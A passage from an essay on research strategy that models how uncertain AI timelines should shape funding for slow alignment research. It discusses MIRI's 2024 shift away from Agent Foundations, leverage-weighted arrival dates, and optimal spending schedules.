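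With a rising rate, the remaining work also needs a higher chance of success at the review to justify another 3 units. The minimum is 13% under the straight-line model, compared with 5% under the constant rate and 4% under the two-rate mixture. To compete with results that are five years away, results that are ten years away must be 1.4 times as valuable at the start of the straight-line model and 2.3 times as valuable at year ten. Under the mixture, the multiple falls from 1.3 to 1.2.

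When a program's length is uncertain, a funder can judge its chances better by whether it has reached a milestone than by how many years have passed. In the program with two random stages averaging ten years each, mathematicians who have completed the first stage by year ten have a 67% chance of finishing before AI under the constant rate and 43% under the straight-line rate. If they are still on the first stage, the chances are 44% and 16%. The milestone matters more when the rate is rising, so it makes sense to tie the second payment to completing the first stage. This works only if the funder can tell whether that stage is complete, which is often hard in foundational theory.

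### MIRI's change of strategy

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, publicly made a decision of this kind. Since 2013 it had worked on Agent Foundations, the mathematical theory of what agents are and how they reason. In its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, published that January, MIRI made policy and communications its top priorities. It would still fund some alignment research, but it had become "more pessimistic that such work will have time to bear fruit" unless policy gave the field more time.

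The update contains all three kinds of news. Little research had succeeded, relative to what MIRI thought alignment required. An engineering-heavy program that MIRI began in 2017 had "largely failed" by the end of 2020, according to Nate Soares, now MIRI's president. AI seemed closer because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some staff more than they expected. Policymakers and the public had taken the risk of extinction more seriously than MIRI expected, which made policy work look more promising.

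In June, MIRI (2024) announced that the Agent Foundations team would leave. Soares and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had come to doubt that this type of work would produce significant results "within the relevant timeframes". Before deciding this, the leadership considered changing the team's focus or keeping it as an independent group with restricted funding. A lack of money doesn't seem to have forced the decision. In December, MIRI (2024) projected that its $16 million in reserves would last just over two years, which met its usual target.

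AI timelines alone don't explain the decision either. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in the autumn of 2023, their median estimate of the time until AGI was 9 years and the mean was 14.6. If Agent Foundations had been a twenty-year program, it would have had about nine years left in early 2024, and roughly even odds of finishing before AGI. Those odds would have cut its expected value by about half, which is seldom enough reason to stop a program that is otherwise going well.

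Soares and Yudkowsky evidently thought it would take far longer. According to a footnote in the update, both believed that people should not attempt technical alignment at their current level of intelligence. They wanted humanity to enhance its intelligence first and leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted. TsviBT's version of such a plan takes forty years on average. If the median time to transformative AI is nine years and the hazard rate is constant, the chance of getting forty years is 5%. An international agreement that halved the hazard rate would raise that chance to 21%. On those assumptions, someone who cares about slow research could reasonably work on policy first.

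Several critics disagreed about the research rather than about AI timelines. One commenter on the update thought that people might solve alignment within ten years, perhaps much sooner. By the commenter's count, only ten to twenty people had tried original approaches, many with similar assumptions. The commenter added that conceptual progress had come suddenly before, as with Einstein's special relativity. This amounts to arguing for a widely spread g(t). If the time needed to solve alignment were exponentially distributed with a mean of ten years, there would be a 56% chance of solving it before AGI arrives at the rate that MIRI's poll implies. But famous breakthroughs are a biased sample, because they leave out the fields that stayed confused.

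Lisa Thiergart, who also worked on MIRI's strategy update, dissented in a footnote. Thiergart thought research was MIRI's greater comparative advantage in the medium to long term, and wanted to redirect it towards work that could support regulation, such as safety standards. *MIRI’s communications strategy, with the public and with us* objects that MIRI is much more confident of disaster than other experienced researchers, including Christiano. It tentatively suggests working hard on alignment while slowing AI down.

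Others pointed out that a pause is useful only if somebody does research during it. In the replies to MIRI's June 2024 newsletter, a staff member answered that MIRI still sponsored some alignment work, but that its leaders didn't have enough hope for Agent Foundations. The leaders could consistently believe that research needs more time and that Agent Foundations wasn't the best way to use that time.

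Stopping had drawbacks that the staged-payment example leaves out. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, a former member of the team reports losing much of their research time in the first half of 2024 to the decision process and then to grant applications and job hunting. Supporters set up a new organisation for several of the researchers, but it raised relatively little money. If a funder later learns that AI is further away than it seemed, it can't simply restart a team that has dispersed. This favours continuing when the decision is close, or keeping a small group together at low cost.

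MIRI has since become more definite. In December 2024 it wrote that alignment research, at MIRI and in the wider field, had "gone far too slowly to prevent disaster". A year later, MIRI (2025) said it still supported a small amount of in-house alignment research, alongside its communications and governance teams. In *The Problem* (2024), revised the same month, MIRI would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and said it would be "moderately surprised" if such AI were still two decades away. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reports that in October 2026 Soares thought humanity more likely than not had less than ten years left. As a constant rate, that is a yearly chance of at least 6.7%, compared with 7.4% from the 2023 poll, though Soares was talking about extinction and the poll was about AGI.

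Even in hindsight, it is unclear whether the research was a mistake. In the comments on MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee, speaking personally, called Agent Foundations a "slam dunk at the time" because many of its ideas became basic to later discussions of agency. The employee also thought a large research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet, even though it produced essentially nothing. A prospective donor asked how outsiders could judge such claims, which is difficult partly because MIRI had kept much of its research private by default, for fear of speeding up AI. People also still disagree about how much to focus on aligning AI and how much on slowing it down. *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?* (Herd and cousin_it, 2026) notes that both approaches still receive substantial money and effort, although its two writers, who began on opposite sides,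 ended up agreeing on many points.

### If AI and the research speed up together

If AI speeds up the research, treating the program's length as independent of AI's arrival makes slow programs look worse than they are. Suppose AI tools double the mathematicians' pace on a twenty-year program during the last five years before transformative AI arrives. They then finish in time if AI takes at least fifteen years instead of twenty, which raises their chance from 37% to 47% under the constant rate and from 15% to 34% under the straight-line one. One commenter on the June 2024 newsletter wanted the research to be ready if AI could help with it, and so at first thought MIRI was wrong to drop its team. After talking with the team, the commenter concluded that a separate organisation would suit the work better. The effect is different if the same insights speed up both the research and AI. Suppose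 there is an even chance that new ideas about how minds work will halve both the program's length and the wait for AI. The order in which the two finish doesn't change, so under the straight-line model a twenty-year program still has a 15% chance. A funder who treated the two speed-ups as independent would estimate 23%, by counting futures in which the research is fast and AI is slow. For a five-year program, the same mistake would give an estimate of 84% when the true chance is 89%. A slow program therefore benefits from an uncertain length only if its breakthroughs don't also speed up AI.

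## From survival probability to funding decisions

Weighting a program by S(T), the chance that it finishes before transformative AI arrives, assumes that its results matter equally however long afterwards AI arrives. The mathematicians' theory, ready at the end of 2046, would count the same whether AI came in 2047 or 2090. But in 2047 it might be the best theory available, while by 2090 governments might have worked on alignment for decades and somebody else might have found the same theory.

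### Weighting arrival dates by leverage

Leverage is how much good a unit of work does, given that AI arrives at a particular date. Let ℓ(t) be the leverage if AI arrives at time t, on a scale where immediate arrival has a leverage of 1. As before, f(t) is the probability density of arrival at t, seen from today. A program that matures at T can help in every future where AI arrives later than that, so its value is

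expected value = V × q × ∫ f(t) × ℓ(t) dt,

with the integral running from T onward. If ℓ(t) is always 1, the integral is just the probability that AI arrives after T.

An alignment program's weight should be lower than S(T), because S(T) includes the chance that nobody ever builds transformative AI, in which case the research has little value. A forecaster who puts S(20) at 36%, and the chance that transformative AI never arrives at 10%, should give the mathematicians' program a weight of 26%.

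Suppose the hazard rate is a constant 0.05, and leverage falls by a continuous 5% for each year that AI takes to arrive. The integral is then

∫ 0.05 × exp(−0.05t) × exp(−0.05t) dt = ½ × exp(−0.1T).

The ½ is the same for every program, so it cancels when a funder compares two of them, leaving a discount of 10% a year, twice the hazard rate. To match a five-year program, a twenty-year program must be 4.5 times as valuable, compared with 2.1 times if leverage were constant.

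The discount doubles because of which futures a delay removes. If a program takes a year longer, it misses the futures where AI arrives during that year, which are 5% of those remaining. These are also the futures in which its results would have done the most good, with twice the average leverage of the later ones. In general, the rate at which a program loses value by finishing later is

h(T) × ℓ(T) / (average leverage if AI arrives after T).

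If leverage grew by 2% a year instead, the discount would be only 3%. Disagreement about leverage can therefore matter as much as disagreement about the hazard rate.

### Reasons to work early or late

Ord considered the timing of work on existential risk in a 2014 article for the Global Priorities Project. The main reason he gives for waiting is what he calls nearsightedness. People see distant problems less clearly, so they are more likely to work on the wrong one. Someone might spend ten years making self-improving AI safer and then learn that another part of the problem mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway.

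Ord gives four reasons to start some kinds of work early. A movement heading in the wrong direction loses less if it changes course sooner. People benefit from training for longer if they get it at the start of their careers. Money and movements can grow, and Ord thinks an hour of early recruiting could plausibly produce a hundred hours of work later. Finally, work needs an early start if it has many stages that must be done in order, a property he calls serial depth.

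Ord guessed that research on a specific risk could be worth less than a tenth as much in 2014 as it would be later, while work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much. He therefore favoured building general resources for a decade and leaving most specific research until afterwards. One reader objected that a movement needs interesting research to attract people, and that researchers learn things from concrete problems that they can't learn by planning. Ord's article already allowed for some early research on those grounds.

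The mathematicians have a reason to wait, since they might be working on the wrong theory, but also a reason to start early, since their work has to go through many stages in order. Ord was least sure about this second factor, serial depth, because the business examples he knew of involved delays of a couple of years at most.

The hazard rate determines whether waiting makes sense. Suppose that after waiting ten years, the mathematicians would understand the problem well enough to make their twenty-year program worth ten times as much if finished in time, but they would finish in year 30 instead of year 20. With a constant rate and a median of twelve years, the program would keep 56% of its chance of finishing in time, so waiting would multiply its value by 5.6. Under Ord's 2026 forecast, with a rate of 1.8% a year after 2038, waiting would multiply its value by 8.3. Under the straight-line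 model with the same median, the program would keep only 9% of its chance, so waiting would slightly reduce its value.

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) gives another reason to work on scenarios where AI arrives early. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, even to the nearest factor of ten, the chance of solving it should rise roughly with the logarithm of the total work done. An extra year of work then raises that chance by an amount proportional to 1/x, where x is the total work done by the deadline. If AI arrives early, x is small, so each year of work matters more.

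Cotton-Barratt compared AI arriving within twenty years with AI arriving in the fifty years after that. The value of extra work on early arrival, relative to late arrival, is the product of three ratios:

(probability of early / late) × (relevance of today's work, early / late) × (total work, late / early).

A handful of researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave estimates with medians of 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Multiplying these medians implies that work on early arrival is about 3.3 times as valuable as work on later arrival, even though the researchers thought early arrival was much less likely.

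A second calculation assumed that work today attracts more work later, so that a 1% increase now remains a 1% increase at the deadline. The advantage of a small total then disappears, and the result depends on how much work people have already done on each case. This made work on late arrival about 1.5 times as valuable as work on early arrival. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two results and concluded that both kinds of work deserved funding. The individual estimates varied enough to reverse the answer, with those for the ratio of total work ranging from 1.4 to 30.

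Since 2015, forecasts have changed far more than these arguments have. Ord's 2026 forecast gives about a 57% chance of arrival within twenty years and 26% in the following fifty, a ratio of 2.2 instead of 0.22. With the other medians unchanged, both calculations would now favour early arrival, by factors of 33 and 6.6. The other medians are probably out of date too, but they would have to change a lot to reverse the second result, and even more to reverse the first.

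### Do early arrivals offer more leverage?

Greenblatt made a similar case in his reply to Ord's 2026 essay, which argued that people underrate work that takes five years or more. He agreed that forecasts should be broad, but thought most people should still focus on early arrival. He argued that fewer people will have worked on the problem by then, and that it is easier to plan for a world that resembles today's. He also thought that early arrival is more dangerous, which leaves more risk to remove, and that people think more clearly about concrete, nearby problems.

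His other argument is that work aimed at early arrival remains useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at late arrival is less useful if AI comes early. Suppose a quick project keeps 60% of its usefulness if AI takes more than five years, and a slow project is useless if AI arrives sooner. Let L be the leverage of late arrival relative to early arrival. With Greenblatt's even odds that AI arrives within five years, the slow project is better only if L is above 2.5. With Ord's 1 in 5 chance, it is better if L is above about 0.6. So Greenblatt and Ord could agree on L and on how much usefulness the quick project keeps, and still choose different projects.

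*Timelines to what?*, a 2026 post on the blog of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, quantifies leverage. It starts with a distribution over when important decisions about AI will be made, which may be before or after any particular technical milestone. Greenblatt endorsed giving 15% of the importance to decisions before 2029, 25% to 2029–2032, 20% to 2033–2036 and 40% to later years. To allow for leverage, the post multiplies the first figure by 3 and the last by a third. Rescaled to total 100%, the weights become 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%.

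The post applies this to someone who could spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree that would make them 40% more effective afterwards. If we count only the years to 2036 and consider only the importance of decisions, taking the degree scores 63 and skipping it scores 60. If we also include leverage, taking the degree scores 61 and skipping it scores 87, because the student would miss the two years that matter most. According to the post, long-term research does worse than a degree because researchers also have to guess years ahead what AI development will look like.

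The factors of 3 and a third are very rough, since they come from median answers to a somewhat different question in a 2024 internal survey. According to the post, they could be totally wrong. Still, they allow a comparison with the smooth 5% decline. The next table shows how many times as valuable a twenty-year program's results must be to match those of a five-year program. All three hazard models have a median of twelve years, and the calculations start from January 2027.

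| Hazard model | Constant leverage | Leverage falls 5% a year | Leverage falls in steps, as in *Timelines to what?* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 5.8% | 2.4 | 5.0 | 3.6 |
| Straight line | 6.1 | 10.5 | 9.8 |
| Ord's forecast, rising then falling | 1.9 | 6.4 | 2.9 |

Ord's forecast is the most favorable to slow research if leverage is constant, but not if leverage keeps falling by 5% a year. Much of his 43% chance of getting twenty years comes from arrival dates many decades away, when leverage would have almost disappeared. In the step version, leverage stops falling after 2036, so those late arrival dates still add some value. A funder who relies on a long tail to justify slow research therefore needs a view about leverage in the tail. The straight-line model has almost no tail, so its results hardly depend on which kind of falling leverage is used.

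Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) disputes the assumption that work has less leverage the later AI arrives. It compares scenarios in which AI research and development is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045, and distinguishes reducing the risk that AI takes over from improving the future if it doesn't. The value of reducing takeover risk is the size of the reduction multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover. If AI arrives in 2027, there may be more risk to reduce, but the future without a takeover may be worth less, perhaps because a handful of people seize power.

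Two contributors, Mia and Will, estimated how good the future would be if there were no takeover. Each multiplied the probabilities of avoiding an extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes such as war and engineered pandemics, giving power to people with good enough values, and avoiding later failures of reflection or cooperation.

| Value of the future if AI research is automated by the end of | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
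|---|---|---|---|
| Mia's estimate | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Will's estimate | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Both think preventing a takeover would be worth the most if AI arrives in 2035, about 30% to 50% more than if it arrives in 2027. They think power is more likely to become concentrated if AI arrives in 2027, and that authoritarian governments, China's in particular, will have more influence if it arrives in 2045. Leaving aside how likely each date is, someone should therefore focus on 2027 only if they could reduce the risk by at least that much more in that case than if AI arrived in 2035.

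Forethought thinks researchers and policymakers who already know the field may well meet this condition. Funders probably don't, because new organisations need time before they can use large sums, and later funders might be able to pay for huge amounts of AI labour. Forethought tentatively favours dates around 2045 for work on improving the future after a takeover has been avoided, mainly because it expects the chance of avoiding one to be higher by then.

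These estimates are fragile. Mia and Will describe some of their numbers as illegible guesses, and say that on a different day they might have ranked 2027 highest. Mia's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not the printed 0.14, and correcting this reduces the advantage of 2035 over 2045 from 93% to 75%. Nobody estimated how much risk people could remove at each date, which is half of the calculation.

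The mathematicians' theory is meant to prevent a takeover, and it would help only if transformative AI arrives after 2046. By these estimates, preventing a takeover is worth about 40% less at that point than in 2035. The reduction in *Timelines to what?* is larger, a factor of three. The argument that later arrival offers more leverage mostly supports other kinds of slow work, such as building institutions for a world that already has advanced AI. Greenblatt called this the counterargument he was most sympathetic to, though he doesn't currently accept it.

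### How fast to spend

A funder must also decide how much money to spend this year and how much to save. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models this decision for a single funder who controls all the money for reducing AI risk and wants to maximise the chance that AGI goes well.

The funder can buy research or influence. Research includes technical knowledge and skilled people, and influence is the degree of control over how developers build AGI. The model treats both as stocks, like water in a leaking tank. With the default settings, money M, research R and influence I change according to

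dM/dt = r × M − x_R − x_I

dR/dt = x_R^0.3 − 0.03 × R

dI/dt = c(t) × x_I^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25 × I.

Here r is the growth rate of unspent money, and x_R and x_I are the yearly spending on research and influence. Spending has diminishing returns because its exponents are 0.3 and 0.2, so doubling the research budget adds only 23% to the research produced that year. Research loses 3% of its value a year, and influence loses half its value in under three years. Existing influence makes it easier to gain more, but c(t) falls as other people compete for developers' attention.

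The two stocks combine into a single measure of preparedness, P, in which one can partly substitute for the other. The chance of success if AGI arrives at a given moment is an S-shaped function of it,

Q = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (P − P₀))),

where k sets how steep the curve is and P₀ is the preparedness that gives even odds. The funder then chooses a schedule to maximise

∫ f(t) × Q(t) × exp(−0.02t) dt,

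where the 2% discount allows for other catastrophes and f(t) is a log-normal arrival distribution fitted to the user's forecast.

The model therefore calculates leverage instead of assuming it. On an S-shaped curve, extra preparedness raises the chance of success most when that chance is near 50%, where the gain is about 6.5 times as large as at 4%. If alignment is very hard and AI arrives soon, spending all the available money might raise the chance of success only from 4% to 5%, and a funder could do more good by preparing for a later arrival. This is the main exception to the view that early arrival offers more leverage.

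To find the best schedule, a computer calculates how much an extra dollar, or an extra unit of research or influence, at each moment would add to the final chance of success. On the best schedule, the last dollar spent on research adds as much to that chance as the last dollar spent on influence or saved. The problem has no exact solution, so the program searches numerically and sometimes returns a schedule that isn't the best one.

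Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital each year, and in some cases up to 35%. They estimated that actual spending was at most 3%. The table gives their approximate averages for 2022 to 2030.

| Chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022 | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (easy) | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| 10% (medium) | 30% | 12% | 10% |
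| 4% (hard) | 35% | 8% | 5% |

In every row, the best spending rate is higher when transformative AI arrives earlier. The difference is largest when alignment is hard, because a funder with more time can save until it has enough money to reach the steep part of the curve. Ord's twelve-year median falls between the first two columns, which would suggest spending between 12% and 30% a year at medium difficulty.

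In relative terms, following the best schedule instead of spending a steady 4% a year raises the chance of success by 39% at medium difficulty with a 2030 median, but by under 2% in the hard case with a 2050 median. A later extension of the model used two forecasts, with medians of 2027 and 2039. Moving from 40% to 60% confidence in the earlier forecast barely changed the best schedule, so a funder who already gives both some weight gains little from small refinements to a forecast.

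Other inputs matter more. The model assumes that money grows at 20% a year at first, slowing towards 8.5%. Cook based the 20% on growth from $10 billion in 2015 to $32.3 billion in 2022. But more than half of the 2022 figure was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed weeks after the paper came out. Without his fortune, growth would have been about 6% a year. Slower growth lowers the best spending rate, although the best rate stayed above the actual rate in the cases Cook and Corlouer tried. When Cook allowed for uncertainty about nearly all of the inputs at once, the best fixed rate was only 4% to 6% a year.

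The model can represent slow, serial research, where progress depends on a few people solving a few problems, by making research more expensive as it accumulates. The best schedule in that case is to spend faster. This is puzzling, since one might expect a funder to spend more slowly, and the paper doesn't explain it.

Readers raised several objections. One reader, who had modelled the timing of philanthropy as a game in which each funder responds to the others, thought the single-funder approach might not apply. The same reader also found mistakes large enough to make the quantitative conclusions unreliable. One mistake concerned money that funders spend after learning that AGI is imminent, and it made the answer depend on whether the user counted in dollars or millions of dollars. Cook replied that the main results assume no such spending, but had not yet checked the other errors.

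Another reader thought that lowering the bar for grants enough to spend so much would clearly be a terrible idea, so something in the model had to be wrong. The model assumes an endless supply of projects of gradually declining quality, but funders might already be paying for every good one. Reckless spending might also damage their reputation. The possible shortage of good projects seems to be the most serious objection for slow research, because a funder can't create twenty experienced theorists in a year by doubling the budget.

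Michael Dickens has a simpler model with lower spending rates. Once per decade, a funder decides how much to spend on safety research and invests the rest. AGI's arrival date and the amount of research needed both follow log-normal distributions. If enough research has been done when AGI arrives, humanity survives and the funder can use the leftover money; otherwise, everyone dies.

If the median AGI date is 2050, the best plan is to spend little until a few decades before the median, and then about 3% a year. If the median is ten years away, the best plan is to spend 5% a year for the first decade, and then 1% to 2% a year if AGI still hasn't arrived. An earlier draft gave no value to leftover money and had much higher spending rates. Cook and Corlouer also give leftover money no value, which probably explains part of the gap between their 35% and Dickens's 5%.

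Both models use a log-normal distribution, whose hazard rate rises and then falls. This helps explain why spending in Dickens's model slows down after the median has passed. If the rate kept rising, a funder would not have this reason to slow down. With a constant rate, the yearly chance of transformative AI, if it had not yet arrived, would be the same before and after the median.

Neither model includes programs that take twenty years to produce anything. For those, a funder can compare the value a program loses by waiting a year with the extra research that a year of investment returns would fund. If money grows by 8.5% a year and research has the diminishing returns in Cook and Corlouer's model, waiting a year funds only 2.5% more research, because 1.085^0.3 is 1.025. The delay reduces the value of the mathematicians' program by 5.6% under the constant rate and 17.9% under the straight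 line, so they should start now in both cases. Under Ord's forecast, the reduction is between 1.8% and 3.7%, depending on how smoothly the rate falls after 2038, so the decision is close.

If the funder's money grew by 20% a year, the funder could buy 5.6% more research by waiting. That gain would roughly match the loss from waiting under the constant rate and exceed it under Ord's forecast, but starting now would still be much better under the straight line. Falling leverage strengthens the case for starting now in all three models.

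### Dividing money and people

Diminishing returns are also a reason to fund both slow and quick work. Suppose a funder can support a five-year program and a twenty-year program, each with the same 0.3 exponent. For equal spending, the slow program's results would be three times as valuable if ready in time. The best ratio of slow to quick spending is then

(3 / break-even multiple)^(1/0.7),

which gives the following shares for slow work.

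| Hazard model | Constant leverage | Leverage falls 5% a year | Leverage falls in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 5.8% | 58% | 32% | 44% |
| Straight line | 27% | 14% | 16% |
| Ord's forecast, rising then falling | 67% | 25% | 51% |

The slow program gets at least a seventh of the money in every case, even when it would lose a direct comparison by a factor of three. The shares depend heavily on that assumed factor of three, and a program with a high minimum cost might need either its full share or nothing. But a funder who is unsure which row is right has little reason to leave slow work unfunded.

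People can't divide their time as easily as funders divide money, and they differ much more in what they do well. With constant leverage, the break-even multiple for a twenty-year program runs from 1.9 to 6.1 across the three hazard models, so the choice of model changes the decision only for people whose slow work would be between 1.9 and 6.1 times as valuable as their quick work. A mathematician whose theory would be worth ten times as much as their best quick project should choose the theory under all three models. A policy expert inside an AI company, whose slow options are only 1.5 times as valuable as the quick ones, should choose quick work.

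Ord told Wiblin, according to 80000_Hours' summary, that a five-year project might lose 20% or even 50% of its expected value to early AI, but that this hardly matters if the project would otherwise do 10 or 100 times as much good. He thinks governments and the AI safety community should make sure somebody is preparing for each plausible arrival date, though each person can specialise. He also warns against choosing quick work only to avoid feeling like a "chump" if AI makes years of effort obsolete.

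The break-even multiples are consistent with his guess that a best option taking five to ten years would remain the best about half the time. Over ten years, they are only about 1.3 to 1.4 with constant leverage, and between 1.7 and 2.4 if leverage falls by 5% a year. The best option would beat the second best by more than that for many people, but not for many others. For twenty-year work, the best option should remain the best less often, particularly if the hazard rate keeps rising.

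The mathematicians can't wait to see whether AI is late before they start, because starting late would make them finish late. The popular counterargument that people should work on early arrival now, and leave preparations for late arrival until later because there will be time if AI is late, therefore fails for them, though it works for projects that people can do quickly whenever they choose. Forethought makes the same point about long-term strategies in general.

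Ord's essay also suggests what kind of slow work to choose. By 2035, different companies might lead AI development, China might have caught up in chips, and the technology might have changed as much as it did in the past nine years, which began before large language models existed. Slow projects should therefore depend as little as possible on the details of today's systems. Cook and Corlouer guessed that only 1% to 30% of research on the language models of 2022 would still be useful for AGI in 2050, a loss of roughly 4% to 15% of its value every year. A general theory of agents might last longer, but only if it describes the systems people actually build.

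Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, already has one team planning specifically for transformative AI within the next few years, while its other teams hedge across arrival dates. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with over $1 billion expected in 2026. It has also committed $160 million to Resolution, a new group that will scale up rigorous alignment research, and $10 million towards an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

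Coefficient Giving argues for hurrying because AI may arrive soon and because much more philanthropic money may be coming. Organisations need time to hire and plan before they can use that money well. *we need unhobbled donors* argues that this makes money far more useful in 2026 than in 2028, but doesn't estimate the difference. It urges small donors to start new projects that larger funders can expand later. The hazard rate alone wouldn't justify such urgency for quick work, since a two-year delay reduces the value of projects that pay off immediately by 11% under the constant rate and 2% under the straight line. Most of the case for urgency has to rest on political opportunities that are closing and the time it takes to build organisations.

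If the yearly chance of transformative AI rises in a straight line, the same two-year delay reduces the expected value of a twenty-year program by 33%. Future donors may have far more money, but they won't be able to recover those two years. That favours paying a small group of mathematicians to start now, even if most of the program's budget comes later.

Funding slow research can take researchers away from faster work, which may matter more than the money spent on their salaries. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, so a mathematician developing a slow theory could have done quicker work instead. The first people to recruit for slow research are therefore those who are very good at it and wouldn't contribute much to anything faster.
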